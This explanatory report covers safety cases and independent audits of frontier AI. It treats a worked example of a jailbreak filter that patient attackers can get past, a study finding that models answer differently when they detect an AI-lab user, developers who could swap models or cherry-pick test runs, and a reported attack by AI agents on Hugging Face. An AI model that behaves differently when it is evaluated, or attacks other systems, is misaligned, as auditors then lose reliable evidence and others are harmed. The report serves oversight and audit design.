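Language models can write a first draft of either version. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether GPT-4 could reproduce published safety cases. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, generated cases from a company's own documents and trained a second model to judge whether one statement supports another. The table lists their results alongside those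 of Chen and colleagues.

| Study | Model | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation | GPT-3.5 | 20 sentences about a warehouse trolley | No usable formula for 5 |
| Chen and colleagues, generation | ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 57 fragments of safety cases from 7 fields | Average similarity to human versions mostly 50–80%; 18 fragments matched completely in meaning |
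| Sivakumar, generation | GPT-4 | 3 published safety cases | "Moderate accuracy" and high similarity in meaning |
| Ikhwantri and colleagues, generation | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Documents on one wildfire monitoring system | 70 cases; 307 of 356 pieces of evidence cited a source |
| Ikhwantri and colleagues, checking | BERT | 24 pairs of statements from an independent audit | 88% accuracy |

The five sentences that GPT-3.5 couldn't translate contained no explicit constraint. One was "the goods on the shelf will not slide", and a person had to work out that this means the force on the goods is smaller than the available friction. Of the other 15 formulas, 11 needed variables renamed. For example, GPT-3.5 called the trolley's speed `trolley_speed` in one formula and `rate` in another, which a solver would treat as unrelated quantities. A current model, several generations newer, would probably use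 consistent names if it saw all 20 sentences together. But it would still have to guess what a vague sentence means, and a reviewer is less likely to notice a plausible wrong guess than a failed translation.

The similarity scores have another weakness. The human versions in Chen and colleagues' comparison were published, so the models may have seen some of them in training. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) makes a related criticism of studies that quiz models about notation. One group asked 13 knowledge questions and 6 that required the model to produce something, but the answers are in manuals publicly available online. A model could do well on both the similarity comparison and the quiz without being able to find a hazard that the argument's writers had missed.

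Generated arguments can also look better supported than they are. Trusta produced a tree of 36 nodes, including 13 evidence nodes, from one goal about stopping safely. In Chen and colleagues' sample output, the evidence consists of entries like "sensor test reports". These are suggestions for documents that someone would have to find or write, but in a diagram they look the same as real evidence.

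Ikhwantri and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model search the company's documents and cite what it found. The system produces a JSON tree of claims, arguments and evidence, and saves it only after the user confirms. The 49 pieces of evidence without a citation may show where the company has no documentation. The 307 citations show only that a source exists, not that it supports the claim. They refer to 42 distinct sources, only 22 of which had a recognisable file extension, so an auditor might have trouble finding some of the rest.

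The 88% for their checker comes from only 24 pairs, of which it judged 21 correctly, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%. The product's owner reviewed a sample of the same checker's judgements and agreed with only 42% of them, and with 50% for another version. The owner co-wrote the paper, so hostility to the project is unlikely to explain the low agreement. With agreement that low, a checker like this might help decide which claims to read first, but it shouldn't approve any. The generated cases are confidential, so outsiders can't judge them.

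There is even less evidence about maintenance. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang built a safety case by hand for the part of a self-driving system that predicts where obstacles will move, then had a language model recreate it. They recommend combining human expertise with language models, but they left out change impact analysis, the phase that deals with updates, because they didn't have the driving and simulation data it required. Sivakumar also points out that GPT-4 can answer the same question differently each time. If a model rewrote M's readable version for every release, an auditor couldn't tell which changes in wording came from changes in the argument. It is safer to have the model draft a sentence once, have a person approve it, and store the approved sentence in the data.

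### Do people understand diagrams or text better?

Supporters often recommend GSN as a way to make arguments easier to understand. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) reports that the main benefit for organisations that adopt GSN is a better understanding of the argument. The paper comes from self-described principal contributors to the GSN and SACM standards, and an adopter's impression is weaker evidence than a test.

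Holloway wrote in 2008 that apparently nobody had run an adequate experiment comparing notations for safety arguments. He thought such an experiment would be very difficult to design, because the best notation depends on the readers and on whether they need to write, analyse or maintain the argument. Nine years later, he and Heavner proposed two text formats, one like the outline of a paper and one like a table, and said they would not discuss which was better. They expected newcomers to benefit from the outline and experienced assessors from the table, based on psychological studies of other kinds of text.

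The closest experiments are about security risk models, which show how threats could exploit weaknesses in a system. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports two studies, with 69 and 83 participants, in which people gave more precise and complete answers from tables than from diagrams. *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) found text and graphical annotations equally easy to understand. These results are some evidence that diagrams aren't always clearer, but looking up a threat in a model is a different task from judging whether an argument's premises justify its conclusion.

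Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 17 had used structured notation such as GSN, 13 had used narrative reports and 11 had used both. Many liked structured notation, but four had negative views of it, and one complained that its unnecessary elements distract from premises and reasoning.

There is too little evidence to justify choosing one form for everyone. A developer that stores its argument as data can generate a diagram, a table and prose from it with little extra work, and then test them on its own readers. A useful test question is "which claims lose their support if A1 is false?", because it has a definite answer and requires the reader to follow the argument.

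### Public, auditor and internal versions

Sivakumar points out that publishing a whole safety case could reveal the system's design to competitors or malicious actors. In M's case, the log E1 includes the four requests that got past the filter, so publishing it would give attackers four working examples.

If each item in the data has a field for its permitted audiences, a program can produce all the versions from one source:

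| Item | Internal version | Auditor's version | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 to C3 and A1 | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| E1, the test log | Full log | Full log | Removed, with a note |
| D1, the doubt about reworded attacks | Full text | Full text | Removed, with a note that it is unanswered |
| E2, the record of the drill | Full record | Full record, without staff names | Summary |

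The notes are essential. If the program simply deleted D1, C1 would look stronger in public than it does inside the company. GSN has an "undeveloped" mark, a hollow diamond below a claim, which Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe as showing that an element isn't yet fully developed. A removed branch needs a different mark, because its author may have finished it, and readers should know that someone else can inspect it. In M's public version, the text under C1 could read:

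> We removed the test log from this version because it contains attacks that worked. Our auditor has read the log. We also removed one doubt about the test that we have not yet answered.

The note should state how many claims, pieces of evidence and unanswered defeaters were removed, why they were removed, and who has seen them. Claims that depend on removed material also have to be marked. C0 depends on C1, so C0's entry should show that part of its support is missing from this version. Labels need to be checked too, because a name such as "bypass-by-translation" would reveal the attack even if the text beneath it were removed.

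The public version can include an identity hash of each removed item, which would let an auditor confirm later that the developer hasn't replaced the item. For a short item such as D1, the developer should add a long random string to it before computing the hash and give the string only to the auditor. Otherwise anyone could guess the sentence, compute its hash and see whether it matches.

An auditor with the full version should compare it with the public one before the developer publishes. The top claim should be the same in both, and a note should mark each removed item. The auditor should also ask whether the developer removed anything merely because it was embarrassing, since a program can't determine that from a field containing the word "security".

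## How an auditor works through a safety argument

An auditor has to decide whether a safety case justifies its top claim, and to state which parts she couldn't check. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposed auditing AI this way for machines such as mobile robots, before most safety cases for frontier models were written. Safety standards for machinery usually give a function an integrity level, and each level has rules about which measures to take against faults. According to the paper, this hardly works for machine learning, so manufacturers should argue that the measures they chose are sufficient in the given case. That makes the auditor's job harder, because she has to judge an argument instead of working through a list.

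| Step | Version to use | What she would miss with only the other one |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scope and the top claim | Human-readable, as signed | What the executive meant by words like "material help" |
| 2. Read the argument for sense | Human-readable | Why the developer thought a filter was the right defence |
| 3. Run structural checks | Machine-readable | An expired test or an unsupported claim deep in a long document |
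| 4. Choose which branches to examine | Both | From prose alone, how much depends on each test; from data alone, which claims are implausible |
| 5. Inspect or repeat the evidence | Machine-readable to find it, then the evidence itself | Where the log is, and which filter the testers attacked |
| 6. Search for defeaters | Human-readable, with interviews | Any doubt that nobody has entered in the data |
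| 7. Record the findings | Machine-readable | Which claim a comment refers to, once the page numbers change |
| 8. Give an opinion | Human-readable | The limits of the audit, which don't fit in a status field |

### Scope, first reading and structural checks

The auditor should agree on the scope with the developer before she sees any results. For M, it could be "model M 1.0 behind filter 3.2, offered through the API, until June 2027". This scope excludes the developer's own staff and anyone who steals a copy of the model, so her opinion has to mention both exclusions. The top claim, C0, also needs a definition of "material help". She could propose that help is material if it lets someone complete a step of an attack that they couldn't have completed after a day with a search engine. If the developer won't accept any definition, that is itself a finding, because no evidence could then contradict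 C0.

She then reads the prose from beginning to end and writes a paragraph in her own words on why M is supposed to be safe. She might write that the filter stops nearly all harmful requests and that the developer quickly repairs any gap. Writing this down can show her what the argument is missing. M's case has no claim about what M does with a harmful request that gets past the filter, although M might well refuse it.

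For the structural checks, the auditor should use her own copy of the software, since someone may have switched off rules in the developer's copy. The number of errors matters as well as their content. Two broken links in a file of 500 claims are probably slips, but eighty suggest that nobody maintains the file. In that case, she should ask the developer to repair it before she relies on it for anything else.

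### Choosing which branches to examine

Nobody has time to examine every branch of a large argument. Suppose there are 100 branches, 3 of them have a serious fault, and the auditor can examine 20. If she picks at random, the chance that she picks at least one of the faulty branches is

1 − (80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 49%

which is not much better than a coin toss. She can improve on this by using the data to find the branches that the top claim can't do without, and the prose to judge which of those look weak. Branches where a bad result would have delayed the release deserve extra attention, because the developer's staff had the most reason to be optimistic about them. She should still pick a few at random. A developer who can predict her choices could prepare those branches carefully and neglect the rest.

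In M's case, C0 needs all three branches. The auditor can check C3 in minutes by comparing two hashes. Only one drill supports C2, but she can read the whole record in an hour. C1 supports most of the argument but depends on A1, which has no support, so she should spend most of her time there.

### Inspecting and repeating the evidence

The auditor starts with the log of 1,000 attempts. A program can count the failures, but she also has to read a sample of the attempts that the filter blocked. If many were crude requests that any filter would stop, the block rate makes the filter look more effective than it is.

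She can also attack the filter herself. If it let through 5% of harmful requests, 100 new attempts would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one success, so even a small test can expose a badly exaggerated claim. But 100 blocked attempts wouldn't confirm C1, because a filter that blocks only 98% of harmful requests would still stop all 100 about 13% of the time. To support C1 at 95% confidence from her own test, she would need 299 independent attempts, all of them blocked.

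A repeated test of an AI model can also go wrong if the model behaves differently for auditors. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models don't, so an auditor can't easily tell whether she is getting special treatment. She should run some of her tests from an ordinary customer account.

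Some evidence isn't in any file. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Chiodo's view, giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving her none, and she mainly needs access to people. He overstates this, since an auditor can learn a lot from documents if their links are in order, but he is right about doubts like D1, the concern that M's testers kept rewording the same few attacks. Instead of spending days comparing 1,000 attempts, she could ask one of the testers how they wrote them and check a sample of the log against the answer.

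### A finding that the logic check misses

The logic check on M's case passes, although someone who sends enough harmful requests will probably get one through. To turn this doubt into a finding, the auditor calculates how likely that is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
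|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, as in the test | 2.0% | 18.2% | 86.5% |
| 0.91%, the 95% upper bound | 4.5% | 36.7% | 99.0% |
| 1%, the most that C1 allows | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.3% |

So C1 can be true and still give C0 almost no support against someone patient enough to try 500 times. The auditor writes the finding in prose for the people who have to decide what to do about it:

> **Finding D2** is an objection to the step from C1 to C0. C1 does not show that C0 holds against a persistent attacker. At the test's 0.4% failure rate, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful request past the filter. The safety case describes no limit on how many attempts one person can make. We treat C0 as unsupported until the developer answers this finding.

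She also enters it in the data as a defeater, in the same JSON format as C1:

```json
{ "claims": [
    { "id": "D2", "status": "asserted", "owner": "Lead auditor",
      "text": "500 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of at least one success",
      "successRate": 0.004, "attempts": 500, "chance": 0.865,
      "raised": "2026-11-20", "reply": null } ],
  "links": [
    { "id": "L4", "type": "inference", "from": "C1", "to": "C0" },
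    { "id": "L5", "type": "inference", "counter": true, "from": "D2", "to": "L4",
      "reasoning": "1 - (1 - 0.004)^500 = 0.865" } ] }
```

D2 has the status `asserted` because the auditor has given her calculation. D1 is still `needsSupport` because nobody has looked into it. Most importantly, D2 counts against L4, the step from C1 to C0, not against C1. If she had attached it to C1, an engineer might have tried to answer it by testing the filter on another 1,000 requests, which wouldn't help. Because the numbers are in their own fields, a program can recalculate the chance whenever a new test changes the success rate.

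The developer has several possible replies:

- **The attempts aren't independent.** Someone who sends the same request 500 times will probably get the same answer 500 times, so the true chance could be lower than 87%. It could also be higher, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal.
- **M refuses most of what gets through.** If M independently refused 90% of those requests, the chance over 500 attempts would fall to about 18%. The developer would have to add this as a new claim and test it.
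- **The developer suspends accounts.** With a limit of five attempts, the chance is 4.5% even at the upper bound. Attackers can open new accounts, however, so this reply needs a claim about how well the developer detects them.
- **A better filter would solve the problem.** To keep the chance over 500 attempts below 5%, the filter would have to let through no more than about one harmful request in 9,750. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 29,200 attempts without a single success.
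- **One answer isn't material help.** This may be true, since an attacker might need many answers to carry out a serious attack. The developer would then have to say how many, and put the number into C0.

Combining the second and third replies would probably take the least work. It would also make a better argument than the original, because it treats attackers as people rather than as a stream of unconnected requests.

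### Recording findings and giving an opinion

Each finding needs an identifier, the part of the argument it challenges, and a statement of what happens to the top claim if the finding stands. The claim's owner replies in the same file, and both entries stay there after the auditor accepts the reply. If they are removed, next year's auditor will raise the same doubt and the developer will have to answer it again.

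The opinion should be short enough for an executive to read before a meeting. For M it could be this:

> The safety case for M 1.0 does not support C0, because of finding D2. It supports C1 if the testers were as skilled as real attackers and did not keep rewording the same few attacks. We could not confirm either condition. We examined all the evidence for C1 and C3 and, for C2, the record of the only drill. We did not examine use by the developer's own staff or by anyone who steals a copy of the model. This opinion no longer applies if the developer changes the model or the filter.

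A developer will want to shorten the auditor's opinion to "audited" on its website. The auditor can make that harder by requiring in her contract that anyone who quotes the opinion quote all of it.

### How well reviewers find faults

There is little evidence on how many faults a careful reviewer misses. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, reviewers found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments. The people who wrote and approved those arguments had either missed or tolerated the faults, which is a good reason to have an outside reviewer. But the study counted only the fallacies its reviewers found, so the number they missed is unknown.

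Outside review didn't help in the Nimrod case. Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, signed off the manufacturer's work without reading the manufacturer's reports. If the safety case had stored the unresolved risks as data, a program could have listed them in seconds, but someone would still have had to refuse to sign.

Language models might help in the search for defeaters, but published tests provide little evidence on this. Barrett and colleagues' panel of models only rated defeaters already in a template, which is easier than thinking of new ones. An auditor can still ask a current model for 50 possible defeaters and spend an hour going through them, as long as she doesn't treat the list as complete. A fairer test would be to plant known faults in a safety case and compare how many a model and a person find in the same amount of time.

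An auditing firm can estimate its own misses by having two people search separately. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, so she probably found about half of all faults, which makes

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

in total. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate is usually too low, because some faults are obvious and both people find those. It also requires someone to decide which findings are the same, and that is much easier if both auditors recorded them against claim identifiers.

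### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. These reports are close to safety cases, since each argues for a conclusion about how dangerous certain models are. The first covered sabotage, in which a model's autonomous actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and for future models within a stated scope. According to METR (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other materials. An auditor needs both drafts to judge whether a redaction hides something that matters to the argument. METR still had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust.

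METR wrote two reviews of the next sabotage report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6. One assesses the version of 11 February and the other assesses a version that Anthropic shared on 3 March (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to change the public report to resemble the March version, and promised an updated review if the published changes affected its opinions. In its review of the March version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places.

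METR recorded stronger disagreements about a third report, from February 2026, which had a section on the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questions Anthropic's use of survey evidence, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous. In the terms of M's case, the first objection is a defeater of the evidence and the second, much like D2, is a defeater of the inference, and structural checks would have caught neither.

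The review also notes that Anthropic's report covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't apply to the company's newer Claude Mythos Preview. A reader who saw only a headline about a favourable review could easily assume the report covers that model too.

METR's summaries describe reports and supporting materials but don't mention a machine-readable version. That was workable for a few reports and a patient reviewer. But METR has had to explain in appendices how its reviews of successive versions differ, and anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic answered the objection about surveys has to search the next report for an answer. If the claims had permanent identifiers, a program could list the unanswered objections.

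Anthropic has proposed that the law require something similar of every large developer, in a proposal quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). An independent evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would then publish a review of the report's information, rigour and redactions, including any disagreement with its main claims. The right to ask questions is the most useful part, given what Chiodo says about access to people. Evaluators could also publish concerns about how the developer behaved during the review, which should discourage slow or evasive answers.

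### What the new audit laws require

Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Only Illinois requires developers to have one.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Large frontier developers | The state, and auditors who want its approval | Auditors who check compliance with state law |
| Main rule | An independent audit every year | The state designates expert auditors, but nobody has to hire one | Auditors must register and follow rules on reports and independence |
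| Start | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later | Criteria ready by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Illinois audit checks whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version the Senate sent to the House, defines a large frontier developer as one with revenue above $500 million a year and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under that text, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

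Unlike the eight steps above, this audit checks the developer's compliance rather than the model's safety. M's developer could publish its safety framework, follow it, and get a clean report even if C0 were false. But the audited part of the bill also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who found something like D2 could therefore ask whether the developer's public statements about risk were still reasonable.

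Under the Senate's text, the auditor gets every document reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. But the developer may forbid her to copy documents or take notes, and may require her to read them on its premises. These restrictions make a long prose document inconvenient to review, and they could prevent the structural checks on a data file altogether unless the developer lets her run her own software on its computers. She should settle the terms of access with the developer before the audit starts.

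The same bill comes closest to requiring structured evidence. When large developers release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The bill doesn't define the format, and a plain text file might satisfy it. It covers only summaries and doesn't mention how the claims depend on each other. Bills can change in the second chamber, so developers may want to check the wording of the final Act.

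California's laws don't require structured evidence. AB 1405 concentrates on the auditor's report, and its list of required contents is good. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the report must include the scope, the results and the documents behind them, and ways to fix each deficiency. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not evaluate their own work, or assign anyone to the audit who, as the developer's employee, had a major part in its subject in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these rules by following their own professional standards.

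Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), auditors choose their own methods but must describe their metrics and methodologies when they apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO). If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under the law's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier drafts protected developers more. One would have made certification a defence against liability, and a later one would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Governor Newsom has also issued an executive order to speed up the timetable, according to Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*.

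It is unclear where the auditors will come from. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and such people can earn far more as developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's rules, concludes that the state will need more capacity for evaluation and assessment.

### Can an auditor be strict with a paying client?

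Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813, wants governments to license private verifiers. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets standards for outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and developers choose to take part in return for a trusted signal and more legal clarity.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that this competition will lead developers to prefer the fastest and cheapest verifier, so each verifier will check only the legal minimum. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the crash of 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency was reluctant to give the top rating, the bank went to another. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty was years away and never large enough to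 threaten their survival, while a strict agency would have lost business at once.

Scholl doubts that AI customers will demand strict checks the way someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code. Some may see light verification as a sign that a company cares about features, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. He also considers assigning verifiers at random, which would stop developers from shopping around but would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods.

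Freedman and Hadfield (2026), the chief executive of Fathom and a professor at Johns Hopkins, argue for independent verification by citing the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. The public knows about the incidents only because the companies disclosed them, and no independent institution would have discovered them. This is a strong argument for having auditors, but it doesn't answer Scholl's complaint about who chooses and pays them.

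SB 813 partly answers Scholl's objection. An IVO can't accept a fee that depends on its findings, and the state must set up suspension procedures that take account of conflicts of interest and misleading reports. These rules prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a good result, but it can still hire someone else next year, which is the problem Scholl describes. Dropping the presumption of reasonable care may have helped more, because a lenient certificate is now less useful to a developer in court. Scholl's objection applies more directly to Illinois, where developers have to buy an audit every year and choose who does it.

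Auditors can depend on a company for more than fees. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Without that help, an investigator might have had to do a smaller study. Auditors who work inside a company may also come to like the people there. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But an auditor who keeps her distance loses the conversations that Chiodo considers essential.

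Random assignment seems worthwhile even though, as Scholl says, it weakens competition. A government could fund research into better audit methods separately, and a verifier that competes mainly on price has little reason to do that research anyway. A regulator could also have a second auditor repeat a sample of audits each year. This would be slow if the first auditor had left only a prose report. If the first auditor had recorded each finding against a claim and linked it to the evidence, the second could start with the branches of the argument that the first had passed.

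## How an auditor confirms that the evidence belongs to the deployed system

Everything an auditor learns about Model M concerns the system that the testers attacked. If customers use a different system, M's safety case can be sound without showing anything about their risk. Claim C3, that the tested system is the deployed one, is meant to rule this out, and its only support is E3, an identity hash.

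### One name, several systems

A product name alone doesn't identify a system. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) says Google may update the card "as the model is improved or revised", so two people who cite that name could mean different models. For example, Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* describes a June 2025 preview with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, while Google's card is dated July 2025.

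Developers usually identify the system they tested with a written description. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) names a preview version with "default sampling settings and high thinking". One coding result in Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) depends on an internal version of Antigravity, the software that ran the model during the test. These details are useful, but an outsider can't check whether the default settings in March were still the defaults in June.

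Changes can also be deliberate and hidden. According to *NanoZK* (2026), a provider could substitute a cheaper model, compress the model, or return stored answers without its customers noticing. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* points out that even an honest developer can change the risk by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

### What the identity record has to cover

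| Part | What to record for M | How it could change behind the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training produced | A hash of every file, and the numerical precision | The developer serves a compressed copy to save money |
| System prompt | A hash of the full text | Someone deletes an instruction to refuse help with malware |
| Filter | A hash of its files, and the score at which it blocks a request | Customers complain, and the developer raises the score |
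| Tools | Names, versions and permissions | M gains a web browser |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Randomness, length limits and reasoning budget | The developer doubles the reasoning budget |
| Serving software | A hash of the program that connects the other parts | Requests skip the filter when it is overloaded |

If E3 is a hash of the weights alone, it covers only the first row, but C1 is about the filter. Suppose the developer replaces filter 3.2 with a faster one that lets through 3% of harmful requests. The weights haven't changed, so the hashes still match and the release check passes. But someone who makes 50 independent attempts now has a 78% chance of at least one success, compared with 18% at the failure rate measured in the test.

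A better E3 combines a hash of each part:

I = H( H(weights) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(filter) ‖ H(tools) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(software) )

Here H computes a hash and ‖ joins two items end to end. A change to any part changes I. The developer should also keep the six separate hashes, because a mismatch in I alone doesn't show which part changed. Customers who use M through the API can add their own instructions and tools. The developer can't hash those in advance, so the safety case has to state which ones the testers used and which others the claims are supposed to cover.

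### Tang's three steps

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposed a way to connect published test results to a deployed model. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, complains that the "Model 4.5" people use today and the one they use tomorrow might be different models, and that outsiders can't tell whether a published transcript is complete. The proposal has three steps:

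1. The developer publishes an identity hash for each deployed version, and makes its outputs reproducible.
2. It records the safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that attests which code ran, and keeps complete transcripts that nobody can alter.
3. It deposits a copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to when the copy will become public. Until then, cryptographic proofs can show that the model produced particular outputs.

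Tang presents this as a proposal and doesn't name a developer that has adopted all of it. The steps combine seven methods, which differ widely in how ready they are:

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | Cost | Readiness for large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity hash | Two files are identical | Whether the servers run that file | Minutes of computing | Ready |
| Deterministic re-run | This system can produce the recorded outputs | Attempts that nobody recorded | Running a sample again | Possible with suitable software |
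| Signed test record | Who vouches for a result, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the result was true | Almost none | Ready |
| Complete transcripts in write-once storage | Nobody has altered an attempt since the test | Test runs that nobody recorded | Storage, and protection for dangerous contents | Ready |
| Trusted execution environment | Which software ran | Flaws in the hardware, or in code that nobody inspected | Extra computing, legal work and code review | Tried on models that fit on one chip |
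| Escrow with later disclosure | Once public, that the earlier hash and transcripts were genuine | Everything until then | Years of secure storage | Simple in principle, but only proposed |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | A model with certain hidden weights produced this output | The filter and tools, unless the proof covers them | Minutes or more per token | Not ready |

### Hashes and re-runs

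A program that reads one gigabyte per second can hash a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. Confirming that customers are served those weights takes more work, because M's developer might run hundreds of servers, update them gradually, or give 5% of customers an experimental version. The deployment software therefore has to log the identity of every server, and the auditor needs a way to test that log.

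An auditor can use deterministic re-runs to replay some of the recorded attempts on the system that the developer says it tested. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, but it should give the same answer to the same request if the randomness has a fixed starting point. If 50 of the 1,000 records were invented, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer offers the deterministic setting to customers, the auditor can also send the same requests from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers.

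The same system may give different answers even with the randomness fixed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. Occasionally the difference changes a word, which then changes the text that follows. To prevent this, Tang points to a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for running language models. *DiFR* (2025) instead tries to verify outputs despite such differences. If the model uses tools, the transcript also has to contain what the tools returned, because a web page, for example, might have changed since the test.

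### Signed records and complete transcripts

A signed test record contains the identity I, a hash of the test, the date, the result, and a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the developer holds the key, the signature shows only that the developer stands by the record. The auditor should use her own key to sign the records of tests she runs.

For the transcripts, the developer can link each record to the one before it:

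h₀ = H(I), and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is attempt i with M's response. If someone later edits attempt 300, every hash from h₃₀₀ to h₁₀₀₀ changes. The developer sends h₁₀₀₀ to the auditor on the day of the test, and after that it can't alter the log without her being able to tell. Write-once storage protects against a different problem, the loss of the log itself.

Neither measure shows that the developer ran the test only once. Suppose M's filter lets through just over 1% of harmful requests, so C1 is false. A test of 1,000 attempts would still have about a 3% chance of producing four failures or fewer. If the developer ran ten such tests and kept the best, the chance would be about 25%. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a similar practice with ordinary benchmarks, in which a developer tested 27 private variants of a model on a public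 leaderboard and then published the top scorer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the developer as Meta, which did this before releasing Llama 4. The remedy is for the developer to number each run and send the auditor the number before the run starts, so that she can ask about any missing runs. She still has to trust the developer not to run tests off the record, unless she controls access to the test.

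### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the owner of the machine can't read. Trask and colleagues describe how people who don't trust each other can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate so that anyone can recognise the chip's signature.
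2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it. The chip signs the list of hashes, which is called an attestation.
3. The auditor supplies a random number that has to appear in the attestation, so nobody can send her an old one.
4. She compares the hashes with those of software that she, or someone she trusts, has built from the public source code.
5. If they all match, she sends her test through an encrypted connection. The chip keeps everything in the enclave's memory encrypted while the test runs.

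A cloud company and a chip manufacturer could defeat this by working together, but the software is a more likely weak point. An attestation can show that a certain program ran even if that program copies the auditor's questions to the developer. Step 4 therefore relies on public source code.

However, developers don't want to publish all their code. Trask and colleagues propose an allowlist of approved functions, such as adding arrays of numbers, that excludes any function that could send data out of the enclave. The developer may hide parts of its program if software confirms that those parts use only functions on the list. The auditor can hide parts of her own code in the same way.

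### The AVERI pilot

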